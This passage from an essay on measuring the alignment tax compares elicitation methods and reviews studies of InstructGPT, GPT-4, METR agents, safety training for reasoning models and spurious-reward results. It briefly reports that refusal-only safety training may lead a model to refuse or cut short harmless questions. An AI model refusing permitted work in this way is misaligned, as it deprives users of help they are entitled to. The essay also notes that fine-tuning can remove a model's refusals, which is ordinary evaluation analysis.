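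The two ceilings are then equal and the ceiling tax is zero, whatever the alignment training did. At the other extreme, if M contains a single prompt, the ceiling tax is the difference between two ordinary test scores. A ceiling tax therefore has no meaning until the tester states M, for example as "up to 100 prompts, one attempt each and no fine-tuning". Researchers who treat pass@k with a large k as the ceiling are also choosing an M, one that permits many attempts.

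The debate about base models depends partly on whether testers may train the base model or only prompt it. If they may only prompt it, it will probably do badly on long tasks, and the aligned model will show a large bonus. If they may also train it to be helpful, its best achievable score is at least the helpful-only model's, and the bonus may become a tax. Both results are valid, but the second mostly leaves out the benefit of learning to follow instructions.

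Stating M does not settle where elicitation ends and teaching begins. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the training after pretraining mostly draws out behaviour that the base model already had. It accepts that such training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. If a model recovers a skill after a few examples, that is good evidence that the skill survived, but the more examples it needs, the more likely the tester has taught the skill again. The same doubt applies to comparisons between generations of models. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, old and new models follow the same scaling law after equal task training. This could mean that the newer models were only better prepared, or that the training gave the older ones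 what they lacked.

The type of training data matters as well as the amount. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one base model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the source. A limit of 1,000 examples would therefore leave the best achievable performance poorly defined unless the tester also specified which data to use.

### Why a search finds only a lower bound

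Even with M fixed, the best score a tester finds is only a lower bound on the ceiling, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the tax. Suppose the best scores found are 62 for the base model and 60 for the aligned model. Either ceiling could in principle be as high as 100, so the ceiling tax could be anywhere from −38 to 40. The realistic range is usually much narrower, and a tester can get some idea of it by checking whether further searching still raises either score.

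A careless search can also overestimate performance. If a tester picks the best of many prompts using the same questions that produce the final score, some of that prompt's lead will be luck. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The best of 20 equally good prompts would then score about 4 points too high on average if their errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing settings on validation questions. Wang and Heckel trained on the test questions but used the answer to only one. They checked the effect by training on half of MATH500 and scoring the other half, and the results on the two halves were very close.

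The uncertainty matters less for claims that training destroyed a skill than for exact estimates of the tax. If the aligned model reliably solves fresh problems under even one prompt in M, training did not destroy the skill. If the model fails throughout the search, that supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough. A thorough search is slow when M includes fine-tuning. For one small model on GSM8K, direct testing took Wang and Heckel 19 minutes, while testing with their reinforcement learning took about two hours and testing with supervised fine-tuning took more than ten.

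### When fine-tuning undoes the alignment

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes an aligned model's parameters and may weaken its refusals. A high score after fine-tuning therefore shows that the model retained the skill, but not that it can have the skill and remain aligned. Zhang and colleagues ranked models on accuracy and text prediction, not on safety, so their rankings do not show whether the instruction-tuned models still refused harmful requests after the task training.

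A tester who wants to judge the product can restrict the comparison to settings in which the aligned model still passes a stated safety test. Suppose the base model's best score is 70. Fine-tuning brings the aligned model to 69 but removes its refusals, and its best score with the refusals intact is 63. The ceiling tax is then 1 point without the safety condition and 7 points with it. The 1-point figure is the right one for assessing a claim that alignment training destroyed a skill. The 7-point figure is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to ship the aligned model, since the other 6 points are available only by giving up the alignment.

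A risk evaluator should leave the safety condition out, because a determined user would be glad if the model stopped refusing. The permitted methods, M, should match that user's access. Fine-tuning belongs in M if the developer has released the parameters or sells fine-tuning as a service. Otherwise M should contain only prompts, tools and repeated attempts, unless the evaluator is worried about theft of the parameters. Outside researchers often face the same restriction because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning.

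## The view that both models should get equal effort

The equal-effort tax is the base model's score minus the aligned model's after the same stated amount of elicitation effort on each. The main argument for it is that testers can control effort more easily than they can observe default-use or ceiling scores. A base model has no ordinary chat users, and testers can't confirm that a search has reached a model's ceiling. But they can count the prompts tried on each model, give both models the same number, and vary that number to see whether the result changes.

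Defenders can add that a ceiling already depends on which methods testers allow, and that the rules can also limit effort. Testers might as well state that limit and apply it to both models.

Equal effort can still leave unequal elicitation shortfalls. Ten prompts might bring one model within a point of its ceiling and leave the other 12 points short. But equal effort does rule out the explanation that the result came from testers working harder on one model. Machine-learning researchers have had trouble ruling that out for years.

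### Unequal tuning in machine learning

Before training a neural network, researchers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Searching for good values is called tuning. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic tuner to compare the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two newer designs. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials on one of the LSTMs. The results below are perplexities on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

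| Design | Earlier published score | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After tuning, the LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured it. They thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned their own design more thoroughly, and called this "nearly unavoidable during model development". On a third dataset, the tuned designs finished almost level.

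The same thing could easily happen with an aligned model. Its developers see how it responds to chat prompts throughout development, and they probably spend much less time finding out what suits the base model.

The problem persists. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined claims that new optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters, train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No new optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

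Wen and colleagues also found that comparing optimizers with the same hyperparameters is unfair. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, though the two are similar in design. Giving a base model and an aligned model the same prompt is unfair in the same way, because the prompt may suit one better than the other.

### The expected best score

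*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting a result together with the effort behind it. Researchers would plot the expected best score after n trials, for every n up to the number they ran, rather than giving only the best score from a search.

The derivation is short. Suppose each trial uses settings drawn at random, and let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of n independent trials is v or less only if all of them are, so

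P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)^n.

Let F(v−) be the probability that one trial scores strictly less than v. The probability that the best score is exactly v is then F(v)^n − F(v−)^n, and the expected best score is

E[best of n] = Σ v · (F(v)^n − F(v−)^n),

where the sum runs over all possible scores. At n = 1 this is the ordinary mean. Researchers can estimate F from trials they have already run, so drawing the curve needs no further experiments.

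Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of two methods for sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, while a convolutional neural network did better with larger budgets. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same procedure with different budgets and disagree about which method was better.

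Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. The estimate treats the n trials as random draws from the recorded scores and allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. If a researcher ran two trials and scored 50 and 60, the best of two was 60, but the formula gives 57.5. Averaging the best score over every set of n different trials removes the bias. In a simulation with 25 recorded trials, the original estimate ranked the weaker of two networks higher for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. An equal-effort comparison should use the corrected version, because even a small bias can change which model appears better when their scores are close.

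### A worked example with prompts

The same mathematics applies if each trial tests a candidate prompt instead of a set of hyperparameters. The equal-effort tax with n prompts per model is

T(n) = E[best of n for the base model] − E[best of n for the aligned model].

Suppose each model's scores over the candidate prompts follow a normal distribution. The base model has a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so its score depends heavily on the prompt. The aligned model has a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 3. The expected best of n draws from a normal distribution is κ_n standard deviations above the mean, where κ_n is 0 for one draw, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

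| Prompts per model | Base model's expected best | Aligned model's expected best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 58.0 | Bonus of 8.0 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 61.5 | About zero |
| 10 | 65.4 | 62.6 | Tax of 2.8 |

In general, T(n) = −8 + 7κ_n. The 8 is the aligned model's lead on an average prompt, and the 7 is the difference between the two models' standard deviations. If the standard deviations were equal, the bonus would be 8 points at every budget.

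Unequal effort changes the result much more. With ten prompts for the aligned model and one for the base model, the tester would report a bonus of 12.6 points. With those numbers reversed, the tester would report a tax of 7.4 points. These results are 20 points apart, although the models and the pool of prompts are the same.

A comparison at unequal effort can still be informative if the model that got less effort wins. As Dodge and colleagues point out, more effort on that model would not overturn the result. If a base model with one prompt outscored an aligned model with ten, the expected alignment tax with ten prompts each would be at least as large as the measured one. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the model, the budget or both.

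Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how much uneven prompting can change a ranking of models in *One prompt is not enough*. They tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. One model rose from fifth place to third when it got its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first when it got its best prompts and the others got their worst.

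The reversal in the worked example depends on the base model's larger spread, and whether prompt search helps base models more is an empirical question. The formula assumes independent draws, but people usually write their second prompt after seeing how the first one failed. It therefore fits best when testers write a pool of prompts in advance and try them in random order.

### Choosing prompts on separate questions

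The example also leaves out luck, which inflates the winning prompt's score when testers score it on the same questions they used to choose it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With 16 questions for choosing between versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

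Giving both models the same number of prompts does not cancel this error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e the standard error of each measurement. If the errors are independent, the winning prompt's measured score is on average κ_n√(σ² + e²) above the mean, but only a fraction σ²/(σ² + e²) of that lead is real. With 100 questions, e is about 5 points. For ten prompts per model in the example above, the expected results are:

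| Questions used for the final score | Base model | Aligned model | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 used to choose the prompt | 67.2 | 67.0 | 0.2 |
| New questions | 63.8 | 60.4 | 3.4 |

Luck adds 6.6 points to the aligned model's score and only 3.4 to the base model's. The aligned model's prompts are all about equally good, so the one that scores highest is mostly the luckiest. Using the same questions to choose the prompts and to score the models would hide almost all of the alignment tax.

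The labelled questions used to choose a prompt also count as effort. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) noted in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that earlier demonstrations of few-shot learning had used many additional labelled examples to choose the prompt. Without those examples, the two selection methods they tested did only marginally better than choosing at random. Equal effort therefore requires giving both models the same number of prompts and the same number of labelled questions for choosing among them.

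### The unit of effort

Equal effort can mean equal hours, prompts, tokens or computation, and these can give different taxes. Suppose that testing a prompt on the base model takes four times as many tokens as on the aligned model, because the base model's prompts include worked examples. The tokens needed to test 16 prompts on the aligned model would then be enough for only four on the base model. Under the distributions in the example, equal tokens would give a bonus of 3.0 points, while 16 prompts each would give a tax of 4.4. If the aligned model wrote much longer answers, it could instead be the one that needed more tokens per prompt.

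The experiment on film reviews has the same problem, because an equal number of trials gives the two models very different amounts of computing time. One trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while one trial of the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics card. All 50 trials of logistic regression therefore took about as long as two of the network.

Researchers sometimes measure effort in a common unit. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) compares several prompt optimizers, which are programs that use a language model to write and test new prompts. The optimizers define an iteration differently, so the paper counts the individual examples each one evaluates. This is sensible, but it leaves out the work GPT-5.5 does to propose the changes. The paper also limits every optimizer to the number of evaluations that the paper's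 own optimizer used, which might favor that optimizer.

An hour of a tester's work is not equally productive on both models, although hours seem to cover everything a tester does. Most testers have probably spent far more time with chat models than with base models. Practice may partly explain the slightly higher success rate that Anthropic found among longer-standing Claude users. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Skill with chatbots may therefore help little with a base model.

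In the worked example, suppose experience lets a tester write better prompts for the aligned model, raising their mean score from 58 to 62. The aligned model's lead would then last until each model had been given about 15 prompts, instead of five. Testers can record the hours they work on an experiment, but they can't easily record the years of practice and published advice behind them. Dodge and colleagues describe the same difficulty with hyperparameters, where past experience has already narrowed the search for popular models, often by an amount nobody can measure. They therefore doubt that there is a simple way to make a comparison fair.

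One answer is to run the same prompt optimizer on both models with the same budget. This removes much of the difference in human experience, but an optimizer may suit one model better than another. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared six methods on five models, all with the same budget. The paper's own method came first on all five. Three different methods took second place, depending on the model, and each of those three came fourth or lower on some other model. A tester who had picked one of them could have prompted one model well and another badly. The differences were fairly small (the winner averaged 63.5% accuracy and the best of the others 61.5%), but 2 points is enough to create or hide a small alignment tax.

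Testers also have to match the effort on each test separately. On five tasks in the same study, a prompt optimized for one task raised the score on that task by 7.1 points and lowered it on the others by 0.3.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit for comparing improvements as different as prompting, tools and fine-tuning. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which pretraining computation would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount. Researchers measure the score of a model trained with computation C and given the improvement, then estimate the computation C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that score. The gain is C′/C.

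Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds from published results. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 outscored the 175-billion-parameter version when only the smaller one was given worked examples. The larger version took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the worked examples was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. Epoch AI, a research group that collaborated on the paper, says the techniques in the paper typically give gains equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase.

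The unit can put elicitation and alignment training on the same scale. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was measured by how often people preferred its answers. On this measure, prompting the base model was worth more than a 130-fold increase in model size. Fine-tuning on demonstrations was worth more than a further 30-fold increase, and reinforcement learning from human feedback more than a further 130-fold. Davidson and colleagues call this measure overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning aimed directly at people's preferences. Many ordinary language tests showed little or no gain from the training.

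Compute-equivalent gain measures what effort achieves, not how much effort went in. Testers could reach the same gain on two models after spending an afternoon on one and a month on the other. Davidson and colleagues estimate effort separately, but they count only the computation used for fine-tuning and for producing answers, and leave out human labour. That omission can be serious. For one technique, fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the computation used in pretraining, but the data contained 800,000 human judgements of reasoning steps. At five seconds each, those judgements would take more than 1,100 hours.

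Estimates of compute-equivalent gain also vary greatly between tests. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting (taking a model's most common answer), the estimated gain was 6 on school mathematics and 1.2 million on competition mathematics. Davidson and colleagues consider some of their estimates implausibly high. Where extra pretraining barely raises a score, even a modest improvement appears equivalent to an enormous amount of computation. Compute-equivalent gain is good evidence that elicitation can matter as much as a large increase in pretraining, but it is a poor way to set an equal budget.

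### Which budget to report

Even if testers agree on a unit of effort, a single budget gives only one point on a curve. In the worked example, a bonus of 8, no difference and a tax of 2.8 are all correct equal-effort results, each at a different budget. A tester who chose the budget after seeing the curve could therefore choose whether to report a bonus or a tax. Testers can prevent this by fixing the budget in advance or, better, by reporting the whole curve. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that cover an entire tuning curve at once, which would help show whether two curves really cross.

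With one prompt per model, the equal-effort tax is the difference between the models' average scores over the pool of prompts. If the pool resembles what people type, this is close to the default-use tax. With many prompts, it approaches the ceiling tax for a search over that pool. Someone choosing a chatbot should therefore care most about small budgets, and someone asking whether a skill survived training should care most about large ones. Matching the effort makes either comparison fairer, but evaluators still have to choose the budget that fits their question.

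Readers can't place a published result on such a curve unless they know how much searching produced it. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% reported the number of trials.

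## Has published work given both models the same effort?

Published work has mostly not given both models the same effort. The best-known comparisons test models before and after alignment training on the same questions, often with the same prompts, but researchers have seldom searched equally hard for prompts and settings that suit each model. Readers can usually still work out which model got less help, and so whether the published alignment tax is probably too high or too low.

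### Two hours of prompting for GPT-3

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors compared the largest versions of the two models on customers' prompts and preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

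GPT-3 might have lost only because nothing in the prompt told it to act as an assistant. To test this, two of the authors each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with two prefixes, pieces of text to put before the customer's request. They used the prefix that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model on a separate set of prompts, so luck on the test prompts could not inflate its result. With this prefix, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Two hours of work had therefore cut InstructGPT's lead over an even 50% split from 35 points to 21.

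Ouyang and colleagues describe no such contest for InstructGPT. (Its training doesn't count as elicitation effort, because the comparison measures the effect of that training.) More effort therefore went into writing prompts for GPT-3, and it still did worse. A similar search for InstructGPT could only have widened the gap, so the alignment bonus is real at this level of effort. It might disappear with more effort, because four prefixes are very few and GPT-3 might have gained much more than InstructGPT from another hundred.

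The customers' prompts also helped InstructGPT, though less visibly. Customers had written them for earlier versions of that model, and Ouyang and colleagues thought this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Most of these prompts don't give instructions, and they suit a model that continues text. The results didn't change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This was a good check, and few later studies include a similar one.

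High preference ratings don't rule out an alignment tax, however, because InstructGPT was trained directly to earn them. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of particular people. But a model can write answers people prefer and still have become worse at arithmetic or translation.

### The same prompt format for every model

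Ouyang and colleagues looked for such losses by running GPT-3 and InstructGPT on public language tests. They wrote one prompt format for each test and used it for every model. They set the temperature to zero and cut off each written answer at the first line break. They ran most tests both zero-shot and with 2 to 15 worked examples, depending on the test.

They also trained two versions of InstructGPT. One went through reinforcement learning alone. For the other, they mixed in further training on ordinary pretraining text, in the hope of preserving skills that the reinforcement learning would otherwise damage. Subtracting each version's score from GPT-3's gives these taxes for the models with 175 billion parameters, where a negative number is a bonus:

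| Test | Reinforcement learning only, zero-shot | Reinforcement learning only, few-shot | Pretraining text mixed in, zero-shot | Pretraining text mixed in, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 14.5 | 7.5 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 20.6 | 17.8 | 4.5 | −0.2 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 8.0 | 9.4 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| French to English translation | 14.8 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
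| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 3.8 | 3.2 | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a claim) | −14.1 | −9.7 | −10.5 | −15.1 |

Much of the tax on DROP came from the prompt. For the version of InstructGPT trained with pretraining text, adding four example passages cut the tax from 12.3 points to 1.9. The examples raised GPT-3's score by 7.7 points and InstructGPT's by 18.1, so most of the zero-shot tax came from InstructGPT underperforming without examples. This may be because the examples show the model the short form of answer that scores well on DROP. Scoring compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer such as "25 to 44", so a full sentence containing the right figures loses points. An answer that opens with an introductory line would score even lower, because everything after the line break is discarded.

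The SQuADv2 result for the version without pretraining text is harder to explain in this way, since the tax is still 17.8 points after four examples. Either the training damaged InstructGPT's ability or the model needed more than a few examples to perform at its best. Ouyang and colleagues didn't search for better prompts on these tests, so we can't tell which from the scores. They did find that mixing in pretraining text removed most of the loss. But they chose how much weight to give that text partly from results on SQuADv2 and DROP, so the taxes on those two tests may be lower than they would be on tests not used in the choice.

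Identical prompts didn't produce a stable bonus either. The table below gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative. Part of the instruction was for the model to reply that it had no comment unless it was completely certain.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions with answers | 25.1 | 68.9 | 43.8 |
| The instruction | 22.6 | 49.4 | 26.8 |
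| The instruction and the examples | 24.2 | 31.5 | 7.3 |

GPT-3's score barely changes, while InstructGPT's falls by more than half. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning models tended to respond to this instruction with truthful but uninformative answers. A tester who used only one of the three prompts would have treated both models identically and could have reported a bonus of anywhere from 7 to 44 points, depending on the prompt.

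*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compared base and aligned models of many sizes on seven tests of knowledge and language. In the zero-shot tests, alignment training sharply lowered the scores of small models but raised the scores of those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. In the few-shot tests, the large aligned models did about as well as the base models. Bai and colleagues answer the common question of whether alignment training compromises capabilities with "an almost-categorical no" for large models.

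Their few-shot results support that answer, but they don't support the stronger claim that alignment training makes a large model more capable. If the aligned model's lead disappears once worked examples have shown the base model what to do, the lead probably came from the base model doing poorly without examples. Bai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for programming results. They found that alignment training raised the scores of models already trained on code, and they presume it did so by making the models better at following instructions in general.

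Worked examples removed most of a tax on DROP, but they removed a bonus in Bai and colleagues' experiments. Which effect they have depends on which model a zero-shot prompt leaves further below its best. Examples don't always narrow the gap, since on RTE the bonus for the version with pretraining text grew from 10.5 points to 15.1. Still, a zero-shot result alone is weak evidence for either a tax or a bonus.

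### GPT-4 in exams and as an agent

One year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base version of GPT-4 with the version trained on human feedback. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially changed what the model could do.

OpenAI prepared this test carefully. For most exams, it developed its method on one exam paper and then ran a second paper once for the final score. The prompt was formatted as an answer key, with several solved problems and an explanation for each, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. A base model's training data probably included many answer keys, so the model should continue one easily. The report doesn't say which version of GPT-4 the researchers used while refining the method. They may well have used the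 trained version, since the publicised exam scores came from it, and that would make the tax look slightly lower than it was.

The near-tie is also imprecise. The base model did better on 15 exams and the trained model on 13, with differences as large as 13 points in both directions. Many of these differences are due to chance. The base model's 13.3-point lead in AP Microeconomics, for example, comes to four questions out of 30. If we treat the 28 differences as independent, the standard error of their average is about 1.3 points, so the results are compatible with training having lowered the average score by around 2 points or raised it by around 3. A large change in either direction is unlikely on this kind of question.

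OpenAI left the essays and other written answers out of the comparison, explaining that its way of collecting them, a plain instruction, probably favoured a model that had learned to follow instructions. Including them would very likely have produced a bonus, and it would have been hard to tell how much of it came from better writing. Leaving them out was right for a fair comparison, but the 0.3-point difference therefore doesn't cover written work. The report's main results can't supply that comparison, because OpenAI gives exam scores for the trained version and scores on most academic tests for the base version.

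METR's experiments with GPT-4 had a very different result. METR turned several versions of the model into agents by connecting them to a simple program that lets a model take a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer. The 195 tasks included programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. The base model succeeded on 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%.

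METR spent only a day or two rewriting the base model's prompt and adding a demonstration of an agent at work. It expected that more work would improve the base model's result and shrink the gap. The choice of tasks also favoured the trained models. METR looked for tasks that were suitably difficult for recent agents, and it included some groups of tasks only after an agent built on the later GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one. Nobody checked whether the tasks were equally suitable for a base model. Both imbalances increase the bonus.

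It is hard to say how much of the 25-point difference would remain with equal effort. METR put considerably more work into the June version. It improved the tools and prompts and added a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. If the same work had also raised the base model's rate by 8 points, the base model would still have been 17 points behind the June version with the simple program. But this is only a rough indication, because a model that fails by repeatedly departing from the required format could gain much more than 8 points from a better prompt.

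The exam and agent results are compatible. The base model's shortfall was probably small on the exams, where it had to continue a familiar kind of document and end with one letter, and large on the agent tasks, where it had to keep to an unfamiliar format through a long series of actions. Training may also have taught GPT-4 some agent skills that no prompt would have brought out of the base model.

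### Safety training for reasoning models

Since 2025, several groups have studied a "safety tax" on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an instruction-trained Qwen model to reason. They fine-tuned this model separately on two sets of 1,000 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a response, and made five passes through each set. In the SafeChain examples, the response reasons at length about the request. In the DirectRefusal examples, the reasoning is always the same sentence, which says that the model should not answer the question, and a refusal follows.

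| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen instruction-trained model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |

AIME24 and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains doctorate-level science questions. The last column shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Averaged over the three reasoning tests, the tax is 7.1 points for SafeChain and 30.9 for DirectRefusal.

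Huang and colleagues ran these tests with a standard software package, the LM Evaluation Harness. They don't report the temperature, the token limit or any search for prompts that suited either model, and they describe no attempt to recover the lost performance. Using the same package for all the models probably kept many settings identical, but it doesn't show how much better each model could have performed.

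This matters most for DirectRefusal. After that training, the model did worse on all three tests than the Qwen model did before it learned to reason at length. Training on a thousand refusals could have damaged its mathematical ability that badly, or it could have taught the model to cut its reasoning short or refuse, even when the question was harmless. In the second case, a prompt that made it reason at length might recover much of the score. The 30.9-point tax would then be far too high as an estimate of the ability that training destroyed, though it would still be a fair estimate of what an ordinary user would lose.

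The 7.1-point tax for SafeChain is less certain than the larger one. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so its drop from 40% to 30% amounts to three problems, yet it counts as much in the average as the 4.2-point drop on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The tax also varied with the starting model. After SafeChain training, GPQA scores fell by 1 point for a reasoning model from DeepSeek and by 8 points for another model, LIMO. LIMO didn't become safer either, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, which would make them similar to its own way of reasoning.

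SafeChain found that training on its dataset could improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues note that their results contradict this. The two papers may disagree because they trained different models or tested them differently, and it is hard to know which without full settings for both. A change of prompt or token limit can easily produce a difference of a few points.

Later work has mostly tried to lower the tax by changing the training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier attempts, including safety examples that activate what a model already knows about safety and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also mentions a finding that safety training with shorter reasoning can give a better balance between safety and reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with DirectRefusal,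 which had the shortest reasoning and the largest tax. Perhaps training on a single fixed sentence does harm that training on other short reasoning doesn't.

These methods could be reducing a loss of skill or a loss of the habit of using it, and a lower tax under one set of test conditions doesn't show which. The usual definition of the tax, as in *SAVeR²*, omits the test conditions, so the question is easy to overlook. Yuan's second round of marking, which used a more forgiving rule, is an exception to the general practice.

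### Low starting scores in reasoning research

Researchers have examined unequal effort more closely in RLVR, which aims to improve reasoning rather than alignment. Chandak and colleagues audited seven papers and found that most had understated the starting model's score. Testers could get the higher scores published elsewhere by using the correct format, extracting answers from the text more reliably, choosing the recommended temperature, allowing enough tokens and adding worked examples, none of which takes unusual skill in prompting.

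The audit compared published scores without retesting any model, so some of its own comparisons were uneven. Alibaba's official scores for its starting models used worked examples, while some of the trained models had been tested without them. Chandak and colleagues accept that this isn't fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether the training was worthwhile, but it doesn't measure what the training added, because the trained model might have improved with examples too.

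The same difficulty affects the audit's best-known case, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which random rewards appeared to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points. The gain is only about 6 points when calculated from Hochlehnert and colleagues' higher starting score. Two other groups had measured almost the same starting score as Hochlehnert and colleagues, 63.6% and 64.8%. *Spurious Rewards* also reported that rewards for incorrect answers raised the model's accuracy by 24.6 points and rewards for correct answers raised it by 28.8, or 29.1 in a later version.

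The smaller figure assumes that better testing would not also raise the trained model's score, and a critic of the audit objected to this. The auditors agreed that retesting all the models would be best, but as far as they knew, the trained models were not publicly available. Other results make the objection less likely to be right. The model trained with random rewards scored about 70% in the original test. If its score rose by 15 points, as the starting model's did, it would reach about 86%, higher than several models trained from the same starting model with conventional methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three of these from other groups, which scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, and Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9%.

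The result for the model trained with correct rewards supports the same conclusion. That model scored about 78% in the original test, already within the range that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for comparable models under better conditions. Better testing therefore seems to raise the starting model's score much more than the trained models' scores. The true gain from random rewards is probably closer to 6 points than to 21.

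The original researchers later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as random rewards had. The default prompt is a plausible cause of the low starting score in *Spurious Rewards*, which was about 49%, close to the 50.6% that Liu and colleagues measured with the Qwen chat template.

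*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and reached a similar conclusion. The scores of two Qwen base models fell sharply when the official chat template was added, and the paper concluded that the starting score was probably too low. The same training produced only marginal gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to use the template. This would be expected if random rewards mainly helped the base model handle the format, but the instruction-trained model also started with a higher score and had less room to improve.

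Coping with the format may not be the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes three competing accounts and considers the question open:

- The training algorithm limits how far a single update can change the model, and this limit may strengthen habits that the model already has, such as reasoning in the form of computer code.
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.
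- What matters may be the strength of the model, since similar gains have appeared in some models from outside the Qwen family.

On the first two accounts, training brings out something the model already had, either a habit or a memory of the answers. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

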